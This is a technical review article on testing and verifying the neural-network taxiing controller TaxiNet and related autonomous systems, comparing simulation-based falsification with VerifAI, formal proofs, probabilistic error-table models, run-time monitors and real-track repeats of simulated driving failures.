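*ScenicRules* corrects some of its scores. The natural measure for leaving the road is the area of the car outside it, but this stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so a car on the verge would score the same as one 50 m into a field. *ScenicRules* therefore adds the square of the distance from the road. For collisions, it uses the change in kinetic energy, which distinguishes a scrape from a crash.

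Other choices have no obvious answer. In one of the 92 situations, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. Swerving to keep a distance ranked higher under the rulebook, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. Small changes to a rule's definition can also change the rankings. The original rule counts a car as on the wrong side of the road if any part of it crosses the line. When the team counted only the car's centre, the ranking changed for 69 pairs of trajectories, and agreement with people fell from 81% to 79%.

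## Boeing's aircraft taxiing network

Boeing gave the Berkeley group a more realistic system to work on called TaxiNet, which steers a plane along a runway. The company developed this experimental system for Assured Autonomy, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Fremont and colleagues, two of whom worked at Boeing, published their study of it in 2020. Earlier case studies had tried VerifAI's functions one at a time, whereas this one covered testing, diagnosis and retraining of a single system.

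A neural network estimates two numbers from each picture taken by a forward-facing camera on the plane's right wing. The cross-track error (CTE) is how far the plane is to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the plane's direction and the runway's. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network with the same arrangement, which industrial partners supplied, though it may not be the same version. It had about 100 layers and more than two million parameters, and each picture was 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. Researchers who wanted to use a network verifier worked with much smaller networks and pictures. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), the network had 32 hidden units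 and the pictures were 8 by 16 pixels. Aircraft taxiing is still a popular test case for verification, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses it as a benchmark.

Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley team which images it had used to train TaxiNet, so the team couldn't aim its tests at known gaps in the training data. After drawing its conclusions, the team learned the training settings, trained its own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. The published figures all come from this copy, which led to the same conclusions as Boeing's original.

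### The requirement and the range of tests

Boeing's main requirement was that the plane should always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline:

G(CTE ≤ 1.5)

Here CTE has to mean the size of the offset. If distances to the left counted as negative, a plane 10 m to the left would pass. The satisfaction value is again the smallest margin:

ρ = minimum over time of (1.5 − CTE)

A plane that strays 2.1 m from the line at its worst moment therefore scores −0.6. (The preprint gives this value with the opposite sign, which Fremont and colleagues corrected in the published paper.)

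For runs that start further out, the team used the weaker rule from the first section, which gives the plane ten seconds to get that close:

F[0,10] G(CTE ≤ 1.5)

F, for "finally", is the "eventually" operator, and the rule amounts to staying within 1.5 m from ten seconds on:

ρ = minimum over t ≥ 10 of (1.5 − CTE at t)

Each simulation lasted 30 seconds, and only the last 20 count under the second rule. A plane that starts 8 m from the line and settles within 0.5 m of it in the first 10 seconds scores −6.5 under the first rule and at least 1.0 under the second. The success rates below use the second rule.

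A Scenic program described the conditions in which TaxiNet was supposed to work. It varied six features.

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Starting distance from the centreline | up to 8 m to either side |
| Starting distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Starting direction | up to 30° to either side |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |

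The program had to choose clouds and rain together because only some of the cloud types in X-Plane, the flight simulator, can produce rain. Rain starts at 25% because X-Plane didn't seem to render any below about that level. The team also tried putting a tyre mark on the runway but removed it because it made almost no difference.

The team chose starting positions from which the plane could reach the centreline within ten seconds, so every failure was avoidable.

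### Four thousand runs

The team simulated over 4,000 runs drawn at random from the program. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of them, and the plane left the runway entirely in 9.1%. Because the runs were random, these figures estimate how often TaxiNet fails in this scenario, with a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points for the first figure and less than one point for the second.

Nearly half the runs failed, so counterexamples were easy to find and an active sampler would have added little at this stage. The more useful result was the table of conditions and scores, which the team used to find out why the plane went off course.

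### Dim light, a crossing runway and a shadow

With only six features, the team didn't need principal component analysis. It plotted ρ against each feature in turn and looked at the graphs.

TaxiNet passed almost every run in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning. At 8 am it did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm the opposite was true. Performance was about the same along the whole runway, except in runs that started between roughly 1,350 and 1,500 m, where ρ fell to about −30, with the plane more than 30 m from the centreline.

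The airport map showed that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m. In the simulated pictures, the crossing hides the centreline and the edge markings. A plane that starts 100 m before the crossing can still reach it during the test. At 5 m/s, the taxiing speed in the 2020 stress-testing study, it would take 20 seconds.

The plane started between 1,350 and 1,500 m in 7.5% of all runs. The typical plane that started there ended up off the runway, so this stretch could account for most of the 9.1% of runs in which the plane left the runway.

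Fremont and colleagues attributed the early-morning failures to dim light. The failures on clear afternoons were more puzzling, because the runway was bright and easy to see, and TaxiNet did very well at noon, when it was brightest. The team compared pictures from different times and noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter, which would explain why TaxiNet did better on cloudy afternoons.

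To test this idea, the team wrote a new Scenic program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, so that only the time of day varied. The team then ran the tests with and without shadows in X-Plane. Performance went up and down sharply through the afternoon when shadows were on, but these fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off.

This is good evidence, because the two sets of runs differed only in the shadows. The setting removes every shadow, not just the plane's, but the plane is probably the only thing that would cast a moving shadow across the picture on an open runway. Photographs could have shown that TaxiNet did badly on clear afternoons, but nobody could have retaken the same photographs without the shadow.

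The explanations for the other two problems are plausible, but the team didn't check them in the same way. For example, it could have brightened the early-morning pictures or painted the missing lines across the intersection.

The graphs also showed failures at good times of day and on easy stretches of runway. Some happened when the plane started at an extreme angle or far from the centreline.

### Network or controller

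To find out which component was at fault, Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs, replacing the network's estimates with the plane's true offset and heading from the simulator. Every run then met the requirement, so they concluded that the network's wrong estimates had caused all the failures.

The braking study used the same idea when it assumed a network that is always right. Using it here also confirms that the plane could have reached the centreline from those starting positions, as the team intended.

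The result shows only that the controller works when its inputs are correct. A controller also has to cope with wrong inputs, and one that did so better might have prevented some of these failures without any change to the network. For example, if the estimated offset jumps from 0.3 m to 6 m between two pictures, the controller could ignore the new estimate and briefly continue straight ahead, because the plane can't have moved that far. The experiment didn't test any such change, so although it justifies the team's decision to retrain the network, it doesn't show that retraining was the only remedy.

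### Three new training sets

The team made new training images with the same Scenic program it had used for testing. It drew a random set of conditions, took one picture and recorded the true offset and heading, then repeated this until it had as many images as the original training set. It also kept the other training settings the same, so any improvement had to come from the images' content, not their number.

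A second training set used the same ranges but chose the conditions with a Halton sequence, which spreads them more evenly. A third set concentrated on the intersection and the beginning of the runway, where the retrained networks still did badly.

| Starting distance along the runway | Share in the general program | Share in the specialised program |
|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 20% | 35% |
| 400–1,200 m | 40% | 10% |
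| 1,200–1,600 m | 20% | 50% |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | 5% |

The team then tested each new network in the closed loop, as it had the original.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| General program, random | 82% | 3.9% |
| General program, Halton | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised program | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the simplest step, training on a random sample of the conditions the system was supposed to handle. The network trained on this sample performed consistently all day, under every type of cloud. The early-morning pictures must therefore have contained enough information to steer by, which the original network hadn't learned to use.

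The intersection was harder, and the network trained on Halton images still did badly there. With the network trained on the specialised images, the plane rarely left the runway there but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. That may be because the markings are missing from the picture. More training can teach a network to find a dim line, but with no line visible it would have to estimate the plane's position from something else, such as the edge of the grass.

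The specialised network also did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway, probably because only 15% of its training images came from the stretches from 400 to 1,200 m and from 1,600 to 2,000 m, compared with 60% in the general program. Fremont and colleagues suggest that larger training sets might help.

Some of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. If each result comes from about 4,000 runs, the gap between 82% and 83% could easily be chance, and 0.6% and 0.5% are about 24 and 20 runs. The gap between 83% and 86% is too large to come from the choice of test runs, but it could come from the training. A network starts training from random values, so training it twice on the same images gives two somewhat different networks. Fremont and colleagues report only one network for each set of images, so readers can't tell how much the results would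 vary. The same uncertainty applies to the fall from 3.9% to 0.6%. A more even spread of images may have caused that fall, but it would be odd for it to do so while barely changing the overall success rate.

### Letting VerifAI choose values in a Scenic program

Someone had to look at the graphs and write the specialised program by hand. The team also wanted VerifAI to find the difficult conditions automatically, which required a change to Scenic.

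An ordinary Scenic program fixes the probability of every scene in advance, while an active sampler has to change the probabilities as scores come in. The team therefore added external parameters to the language. These are values in a Scenic program that a separate sampler chooses. In the syntax of Scenic 3, a program could place the plane like this:

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
ego = new Plane at (Range(-8, 8), VerifaiRange(0, 2000))
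```

Scenic samples the distance from the centreline, because the program defines it as an ordinary `Range`. VerifAI samples the distance along the runway, using the cross-entropy method set in the program's first line. According to Scenic's documentation, VerifAI uses a Halton sequence if the program doesn't name a sampler.

For each test, VerifAI first chooses all the external values. Scenic then treats them as constants, draws everything else at random and checks the constraints. After the simulation, VerifAI uses the score to choose the next values. A tester can therefore draw some features from realistic distributions and search over others. In an example from the study, the colours of two cars follow a realistic distribution while Bayesian optimisation chooses the distance between them.

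If a scene breaks one of the program's constraints, Scenic discards it without simulating it, so there is no score to send back. By default, VerifAI instead receives a special value that marks the rejection, though the program's writer can choose a different one. A very low value would push cross-entropy sampling, which looks for low scores, towards scenes that break the constraints.

A program can also give the cross-entropy sampler a prior, which is a set of initial probabilities. A tester who suspects that the intersection is a problem can make starting positions near it more likely, and the sampler will adjust the probabilities from there. VerifAI can handle only priors that are constant within each bucket, so Scenic may have to approximate a smooth prior with steps.

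The team applied cross-entropy sampling to the network trained on random images from the general program. At first, each 200 m section of runway had a 10% chance of containing the starting position. After around 1,200 runs, these probabilities had changed substantially.

| Starting distance along the runway | Probability at first | Probability after about 1,200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 m | 10% | 5% |
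| 200–1,200 m | 50% | about 1%, together with 1,600–2,000 m |
| 1,200–1,400 m | 10% | 16% |
| 1,400–1,600 m | 10% | 79% |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | included above |

The sampler had found the intersection without a map or a graph. It had also kept assigning some probability to the start of the runway, the other place where the retrained networks did badly. This is an impressive diagnosis because nobody had to know in advance that position mattered more than rain.

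However, it would be a poor basis for further testing. Only about one test in a hundred would start on the other 1,400 m of runway, so a rarer fault there could easily go unnoticed.

### Adding images to the existing set

The learned distribution was also meant to help with retraining. To test this, the team took the network trained on random images, which had an 82% success rate, added 20% more images to its training and validation sets, and trained it for another 20 epochs (passes through the training images). The team tried three kinds of extra image.

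| Extra images | Met the requirement |
|---|---|
| More random images from the general program | 85% |
| Images from the distribution that cross-entropy sampling learned | 82% |
| Images from 1,350 to 1,550 m only | 73% |

The right comparison is with the network that scored 85%, because it had the same amount of extra data and training. The network trained on images from the learned distribution scored three points lower than that. The one trained on images of the intersection scored 12 points lower, which was also clearly below the 82% from before the extra training.

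Having too many pictures of one place does not seem to explain the 73%. Starts between 1,350 and 1,550 m supply 10% of the general set, and adding 20% more images, all from that stretch, raises its share to 25%. The specialised program spreads half its images evenly between 1,200 and 1,600 m, so the same stretch also supplies 25% of its set, yet the specialised network succeeded 86% of the time.

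Something else must explain the difference. The specialised network was trained from scratch, with many more images of the approach to the intersection and the beginning of the runway. Its validation images came from the general program, while the other network's validation set included the extra intersection images. Chance variation between training runs may also have contributed, and the study can't separate these explanations.

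These results weaken the case for training on counterexamples, which the group had promoted since 2018. In the squeezeDet experiments, replacing a few images with difficult ones improved the detector on those cases without making it worse on others. In the taxiing experiments, which measured whether the plane stayed on course, adding difficult images gave worse results than adding ordinary ones. Adding ordinary images raised performance from 82% to 85%, nearly matching what the specialised program achieved.

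VerifAI was much better at finding the network's weakness than at fixing it. Fremont and colleagues report the failed attempts to fix it in an appendix to the full version of the paper, where they are easy to miss.

### What 86% means for a taxiing plane

Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system. They note that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy, and that they completed only one cycle of testing and retraining. They planned to repeat the cycle and to try more training images and a different network design.

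The requirement treats a plane 1.6 m from the centreline and a plane in the grass as equal failures. A better measure of safety is the number of planes that left the runway, which fell from about 360 in 4,000 to about 20.

Neither figure measures the chance that an ordinary trip along the runway would go wrong. The tests were harder than normal taxiing in some ways, because a plane that has been following the centreline would rarely be 8 m away from it and pointing 30° off course. But they were also easier, because each test lasted 30 seconds and started at a random point, so most planes never came near the intersection that a plane taxiing the full 2,000 m has to cross. Since the best network typically strayed several metres there, it might break Boeing's rule on most full-length trips, unless a plane that arrives already lined up with the runway stays closer to the centreline. A few longer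 runs would have shown whether it does.

The rates also depend on how often each condition occurs in the Scenic program's runs. A third of the runs have rain, and 6.30 am is as likely as noon. With fewer early-morning runs, the original TaxiNet would probably have had a higher success rate.

Another reason for caution is that the training and test images all came from the X-Plane simulator, and mostly from the same Scenic program. The improvement from 55% to 86% therefore shows that a network can learn to steer using X-Plane's images of one runway. The study included no real photographs and no second airport. The causes of failure are more likely than the percentages to apply to real taxiing, because real planes also cast shadows and real runways also cross.

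Boeing has since tested automated taxiing on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, at a NASA site in California. Engineers sent taxiing instructions from a trailer, and the pilots could let the system steer (Boeing, 2025). Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* links the Caravan demonstrations to Boeing's joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on how to regulate such systems. Boeing says the project's perception component detects and classifies objects and markings around the plane, which is a broader task than producing TaxiNet's two estimates. None of these accounts mentions TaxiNet or VerifAI, so they aren't evidence that the 2020 study influenced the later system.

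## Proofs and run-time monitors for the same taxiing system

Two of the Boeing engineers in the VerifAI study, Dragos Margineantu and Denis Osipychev, also worked with a group at Imperial College London that proves properties of neural networks. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied Imperial's verifier, Venus, to two Boeing networks. Neither network was TaxiNet, though both came from the same DARPA programme. Other groups produced the proofs about taxiing.

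### Venus on two other Boeing networks

Venus translates a network and a property into linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It then uses a solver to search for values that violate the property. If none exist, the property holds. Given enough time, Venus always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

The first network classifies a picture of an obstacle as "vehicle" or "person", or reports a novel object if its confidence in both is low. It has about 100,000 neurons, and each picture is 255 by 255 pixels in colour, or 195,075 numbers. Kouvaros and colleagues checked the network for local robustness, which means its output stays the same if every pixel value changes by at most ε. They picked 20 pictures that the network classified correctly and ran Venus on each with a two-hour limit.

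| Largest change, ε | Proved (average time) | Counterexample (average time) | No answer in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 (42 min) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 (45 min) | 2 (81 min) | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 (70 min) | 10 |

These changes are very small. An ordinary digital picture stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible step is 1 on that scale, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't state its scale, but on either of these, the proofs in the first two rows cover no stored picture except the original. At 0.01, which allows values to move by up to two steps on the 0-to-1 scale, Venus proved nothing and found counterexamples for half the pictures. In one counterexample, the network reported a vehicle as a novel object.

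The second network helps a plane land at an airport without a control tower. It predicts the probability of a collision from eight numbers that give the position, heading and speed of the plane and of another vehicle. The plane abandons the landing if this probability exceeds 75%. Venus completed every check of this network in less than a second. It proved that no change up to the largest size tested would trigger a false alarm in any of 50 safe situations. Of 50 situations that led to a collision, it proved that the alarm would persist in 48 under small changes and in 45 under the largest.

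Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that some of the counterexamples aren't mistakes. If the other vehicle is going more slowly, there may be no collision, and the plane should land. Venus can't identify these cases because the property it checks concerns only the network's output. Simulating the altered situation would show whether a collision occurs.

Imperial and Boeing have continued this work. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) analysed networks that estimate a plane's position and orientation during landing. According to the talk *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, a central challenge is accurately describing the conditions in which a system is supposed to operate. For a system that uses a camera, this means defining which images it should be able to handle.

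### An image generator in place of the camera

To prove where a plane will go, a verifier needs a model of what the camera records from each position. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network to generate images of the runway. Its inputs are the plane's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two numbers for whatever else varies, such as whether a painted dash or a gap is in view. They connected this generator to a small taxiing network that takes 8-by-16-pixel greyscale images. The combined network has four inputs, which a verifier can handle. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that Katz and colleagues still had to replace their original generator with a simpler network that imitates it.

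Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier calculates the range of steering angles that the generated pictures could cause. Suppose that in one cell the plane is 2.0 to 2.2 m right of the centreline and points 0.5° to 1° back towards it, and the verifier finds steering angles between 0.8° and 2° to the left. At 5 m/s, the plane moves 4 to 9 cm closer to the line in the next second and turns another 0.8° to 2°, so it is then 1.91 to 2.16 m from the line and points 1.3° to 3° towards it. The program marks every cell that overlaps these ranges as reachable and repeats the calculation from those cells.

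If no chain of cells leads off the runway, no sequence of generated pictures can make the plane leave it. Because the program always rounds up to whole cells, it may fail to prove that a safe starting position is safe, but it never classifies an unsafe one as safe.

The method proved that the plane stays on the runway wherever on it the plane starts, provided it points roughly along the runway. The method was inconclusive when the plane starts near the edge and points outwards, probably because there is no time to turn. If the plane starts on the runway and points within 10° of the runway's direction, it always reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

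No number of passing simulations could establish that. But the guarantee covers only pictures that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 X-Plane pictures of one 200 m stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work. The proof therefore doesn't cover conditions like the dim mornings in which TaxiNet failed. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers after seeing odd-looking pictures at the extremes in their first results. This was sensible, but it means they chose the set of pictures partly by looking at the results.

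To check the generator, the researchers measured how far each training picture was from the closest picture the generator could produce. They expected few exact matches, so strictly speaking, the proof may not cover even the training pictures.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* replaces the unexplained extra numbers with physical quantities such as lighting. A proof then covers a range of conditions that an engineer can understand, much like the features in a Scenic program. The study used taxiing only to compare the quality of the generated pictures. Its proofs concern emergency braking and use 32-by-32-pixel pictures.

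That proof procedure begins with falsification, the step that takes the least computation, and random sampling found most of the failures. With greyscale pictures, the procedure took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor to settle all 10,000 cells of starting conditions. It proved 6,536 safe and found a violation in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. With colour pictures, the new procedure had settled just over 80% after 550 hours.

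### A table of errors in place of the camera and the network

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed Boeing's TaxiNet itself, with its full-size colour pictures. They replaced both the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each kind of mistake.

Boeing supplied 11,108 pictures with the plane's true position and heading. The team sorted the distances into five bands and the headings into three (left, straight and right). When the plane pointed roughly straight, TaxiNet's estimate fell in the correct band 67.5% of the time, in the left band 30.4% and in the right band 2.1%.

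At each step, the team's model draws an estimate with these probabilities. A simple controller then turns the plane or keeps it going straight, and the plane moves to its next band. The program PRISM adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure. Failure means going more than 8 m from the centreline or turning more than 35° away from it.

A reader can work out the first two steps by hand from the published probabilities. A plane that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead has a 61% chance of continuing straight, a 27% chance of wrongly turning right and a 12% chance of wrongly turning left. If it turns right, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which in the model counts as exceeding 35°. The chance of failure within two steps is therefore about 1%. PRISM can do this calculation for 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

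The size of the network makes no difference to this method, because the model represents the network only by its error rates. However, the model describes the plane's movement very crudely. In the model, a single wrong turn takes a plane from 12° off course to more than 35°.

A more serious weakness is that the model draws every estimate independently. On a real plane, each picture looks much like the one before. A network that is wrong in three pictures out of ten might make its mistakes at random, or it might be wrong all morning and right all afternoon. The table would be the same in both cases, but the plane would be much more likely to leave the taxiway in the second.

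In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by making separate tables for bright and dark pictures. TaxiNet put the heading in the correct band in 91% of the bright pictures but only 54% of the dark ones. They calculated the worst-case probability of failure over two 20-step periods. In this calculation, the plane had at least a 90% chance of starting near the centreline and pointing roughly straight, and otherwise could start anywhere on the taxiway.

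| Light in the two periods | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn again at every step | 30.7% |

The last row gives the result of using a single table for all the pictures. That result is about ten times too high for a plane taxiing in bright light and far too low for one taxiing in the dark.

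Watson and colleagues also derived a limit that holds for any order of bright and dark periods. It requires a starting distribution for which the chance of failure is at most 30.6% in either light. They also have to show that a plane that gets through one period without failing still meets this condition at the start of the next. The chance of failure over k periods is then at most

1 − (1 − 0.306)^k

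or 52% for two periods and 84% for five. Limits this high are useless for certification, and Watson and colleagues warn against taking the probabilities too literally because the models are so simple. They also analysed a simulated racing car, which was much more likely to fail on a loop of left turns than on a loop of right turns.

An analyst has to decide which conditions need their own table. Watson and colleagues split the pictures by brightness, but not by whether a crossing runway or the plane's shadow was in view. The VerifAI study found both problems by simulation, so the analyst could use its results to choose which tables to add.

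### Watching the system in operation

In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the system as it operates and switches to a simpler fallback, such as braking to a stop, if it detects trouble. The network therefore doesn't have to be right all the time. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), by Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, describes a demonstration of this approach with a neural network that taxis a plane. According to the paper, the reason for using this approach is that current methods cannot verify or certify aircraft systems with learned components.

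Păsăreanu and colleagues tried a monitor on TaxiNet. They looked for patterns in the network's internal values that accompanied errors of more than 1 m or 5°. If a picture produces such a pattern, the system rejects it and takes another. After too many rejections in a row, it stops or switches to a safe mode. The monitor accepted 82.1% of the 11,108 pictures and lowered the calculated probability of failure.

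In their tables, TaxiNet put the heading in the correct band for 76% of the pictures the monitor accepted and 42% of those it rejected, so the monitor does distinguish good estimates from bad. But it rejected only 1,143 of the 3,333 pictures for which TaxiNet chose the wrong band, about a third. The model also treats a second picture's chance of passing as independent of the first's, although a picture taken a moment later in the same dim light will probably fail too.

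VerifAI can help build monitors from simulations. In their 2021 tutorial, Seshia and colleagues use it to generate monitors that capture the conditions in which a system operates safely, with an example from autonomous aviation. Simulations that include both passes and failures are a natural source for a monitor's rules, because they record the conditions and result of each run. For TaxiNet, a rule might hand control to the pilot in the early morning or before the crossing runway.

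A monitor of this kind can use only what the plane can measure. A clock and a satellite receiver are enough for the time and position, but cloud type is harder to measure. The monitor also has to act before the plane reaches the difficult stretch. The fallback must be safe too, and stopping on a busy runway may not be. A monitor cannot make up for a bad network. With the original TaxiNet, a perfect monitor would have had to intervene in about 45% of the VerifAI study's runs.

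### The approaches side by side

| Approach | Question | What it covers | Main assumption | What an engineer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifAI | Does the plane break the rule in simulation? | The runs simulated | The simulator is realistic | Which conditions cause failures |
| Venus | Can a small change to the input alter the answer? | Every such change to one input | These are the changes that matter | Which inputs are close to a wrong answer |
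| Katz and colleagues | Can the plane leave the runway? | Every picture the generator can draw | The generator draws what a camera would record | Which starting positions are safe |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues; Watson and colleagues | How likely is failure? | Every path in a simplified model | The pictures are representative, and errors are independent in given conditions | How the risk depends on light and starting position |
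| Run-time monitor | Is it safe to continue? | The current situation | The monitor reacts in time and the fallback is safe | When to hand over control |

### Which reasons for testing hold up

The comparison supports the Berkeley group's decision to write requirements for the whole system. All three closed-loop studies of taxiing did the same, setting limits on the plane's position or heading. Venus checked a property of the pixels in pictures, which doesn't establish whether a plane is safe.

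It also supports the claim that many of a network's errors are harmless. In bright light, TaxiNet puts the heading in the wrong band about 9% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 40 steps is about 97%, but Watson and colleagues calculated a failure probability of at most 3% over those steps.

The argument that networks are too large for proof looks weaker. It still applies to network verifiers, since Venus often ran out of time and Katz and colleagues had to work with tiny pictures. But an error table works for a network of any size, and the simulator can be a black box as long as it can supply pictures with known positions. The drawback is a much cruder model of how the plane moves.

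Tests and proofs are both limited because nobody fully knows the environment, but tests are easier to extend. If the simulator supports a new condition, adding it to the tests may take one line of Scenic, while adding it to a proof that relies on an image generator requires new pictures, more training and a new proof.

Păsăreanu and colleagues object that VerifAI can find counterexamples but can't give guarantees. A search can't give guarantees, but the VerifAI study's random runs were also used to estimate the failure rate. The light and weather were set for each run as a whole, so the estimate didn't depend on treating successive pictures as independent. For a system that fails this often, random simulation seems better evidence than an error table.

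Simulation becomes impractical when failures are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure. At 30 seconds each, these would take nearly three years on one machine. An error table can also miss rare errors. In Boeing's pictures, TaxiNet never mistook a plane pointing left for one pointing right, but only 2,101 pictures were taken from a plane pointing left, so the true error rate could still be about one in 700. The proof by Katz and colleagues has no sampling error, but their study doesn't measure how often a real camera would record an image their generator can't produce.

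## Simulated failures repeated on a test track in California

All of TaxiNet's failures in the VerifAI study happened in X-Plane, so nobody knows how many would have happened on a real runway. The Berkeley group had already tried to find out whether a car's simulated failures also happen in the real world in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2020 study behind the 2.5 m rule in the first section. Ten people from Berkeley, UC Santa Cruz, the motoring association AAA Northern California and LG Electronics used LG's driving simulator to look for failures, then staged some of the same situations with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

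They used GoMentum Station, a test site that AAA operates near San Francisco. The county's transport authority, CCTA (2022), calls it the largest test facility for connected and automated vehicles in the United States.

### A right turn and a hesitant pedestrian

The car was a Lincoln MKZ running version 3.5 of Apollo, the driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. It turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. The Scenic program varied three things:

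- how long the pedestrian waits before setting off
- how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating
- how long the hesitation lasts.

The team chose pedestrians because so many die on American roads. According to Seshia's 2021 slides, about 6,500 were killed in 2019, which was 17% of all traffic deaths and 53% more than ten years earlier.

The car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian, measured from centre to centre. This measurement needs only one position each for the car and the pedestrian, both in the simulator and on the track. The distance to the bodywork would also depend on the car's shape and heading. The limit has to allow for the car's length, since a pedestrian 2.5 m straight ahead of its centre is only 0.4 m from the front bumper.

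### Seven tests for the track

VerifAI ran 1,294 simulated tests, and the car broke the rule in 2% of them, or about 26. The team picked seven of these tests to repeat on the track. In simulation, the car had failed some of the seven, passed some narrowly and passed others easily.

Repeating the tests that passed in simulation was as important as repeating those that failed, because the failures alone would have shown how often the simulator raises a false alarm but not how often it misses a real danger.

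Simulation also made the track time more productive. If 2% of tests fail, seven tests picked at random have only a 13% chance of including at least one failure.

On the track, a robotic platform moved the dummy. The team repeated the tests for a total of 23 runs.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track | Share unsafe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 24% to 91% |
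| Passed, easily or narrowly | 15 | 1 | 6.7% | 0.2% to 32% |

The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe runs in the first row. None of the 15 runs in the second row ended in a collision.

### How much 23 runs can settle

The intervals in the table are exact binomial intervals, which assume that the runs are independent. They are very wide, so the true chance that a simulated failure repeats on this track could be one in four or nine in ten. Narrowing the first interval to ten percentage points either way would take about 90 runs of tests that failed in simulation.

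The difference between the two rows is more convincing. If the simulation results were unrelated to the track results, a difference at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

Even that is too generous, because repeated runs of the same test aren't independent. The labels in Seshia's slides imply that the eight runs in the first row came from two or three different tests. With only seven tests, a perfect match between simulator and track would happen by chance about once in 35 tries if three of them were failing tests, and once in 21 if two were. So the simulator probably helps to identify dangerous situations, but the study can't show how reliably.

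The single unsafe run in the second row may matter more than the five in the first. If the two percentages held for all 1,294 simulated tests, about 16 of the 26 simulated failures would be unsafe on the track, and so would about 85 of the 1,268 tests that passed. Most of the dangerous situations would then be ones that had passed in simulation.

The figure of 85 is very rough. The confidence interval alone runs from 2 to about 400, and the team deliberately included narrow passes, which are probably riskier than the average pass. But it shows how a small error rate among the passes can outweigh a large number of correctly predicted failures. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of this problem, uses the term "false confidence" for what a tester gets when a system performs better in simulation than in the real world.

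### From 5.85 metres to 1.94

One test's closest approach was 5.85 m in simulation but 1.94 m on the track. It must be the unsafe run in the second row, since only one run that passed in simulation broke the rule on the track. Its satisfaction value in simulation was 3.35, so it had not passed narrowly.

The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre and there was no collision, so the dummy must have been beside the car or off one corner rather than straight in front of it.

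A small difference in timing could produce a gap of this size. At 5 m/s, a car that arrives 0.8 seconds earlier is 4 m further on when the pedestrian steps out. This may not be what happened in that run, but it shows how a small timing error can make the predicted closest distance wrong, and with it the safety result, even when the simulated path is almost exactly right.

To compare whole trajectories, the team used the Skorokhod metric, which allows for differences in both position and timing. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, proposed it for checking whether a model of a control system behaves like the finished system. (Deshmukh is the Toyota engineer from the engine studies.) The metric stretches and squeezes the timeline of one trajectory x, without changing the order of events, to make it resemble the other trajectory y. For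 a given retiming r, it takes the larger of two numbers:

- the largest shift in time, |r(t) − t|
- the largest remaining distance between x(r(t)) and y(t).

The Skorokhod distance is the smallest value that any retiming can achieve.

Suppose a simulated car sets off at 5 m/s, and the real car follows the same path at the same speed but starts two seconds later and stops at the same place. While both are moving, they are 10 m apart, so a moment-by-moment comparison gives a difference of 10. Shifting the timeline by two seconds makes the paths match, for a score of 2. Shifting it by 1.67 seconds leaves a delay of a third of a second, or 1.67 m, so the time shift and the remaining gap are both 1.67. No retiming does better, so the Skorokhod distance is 1.67.

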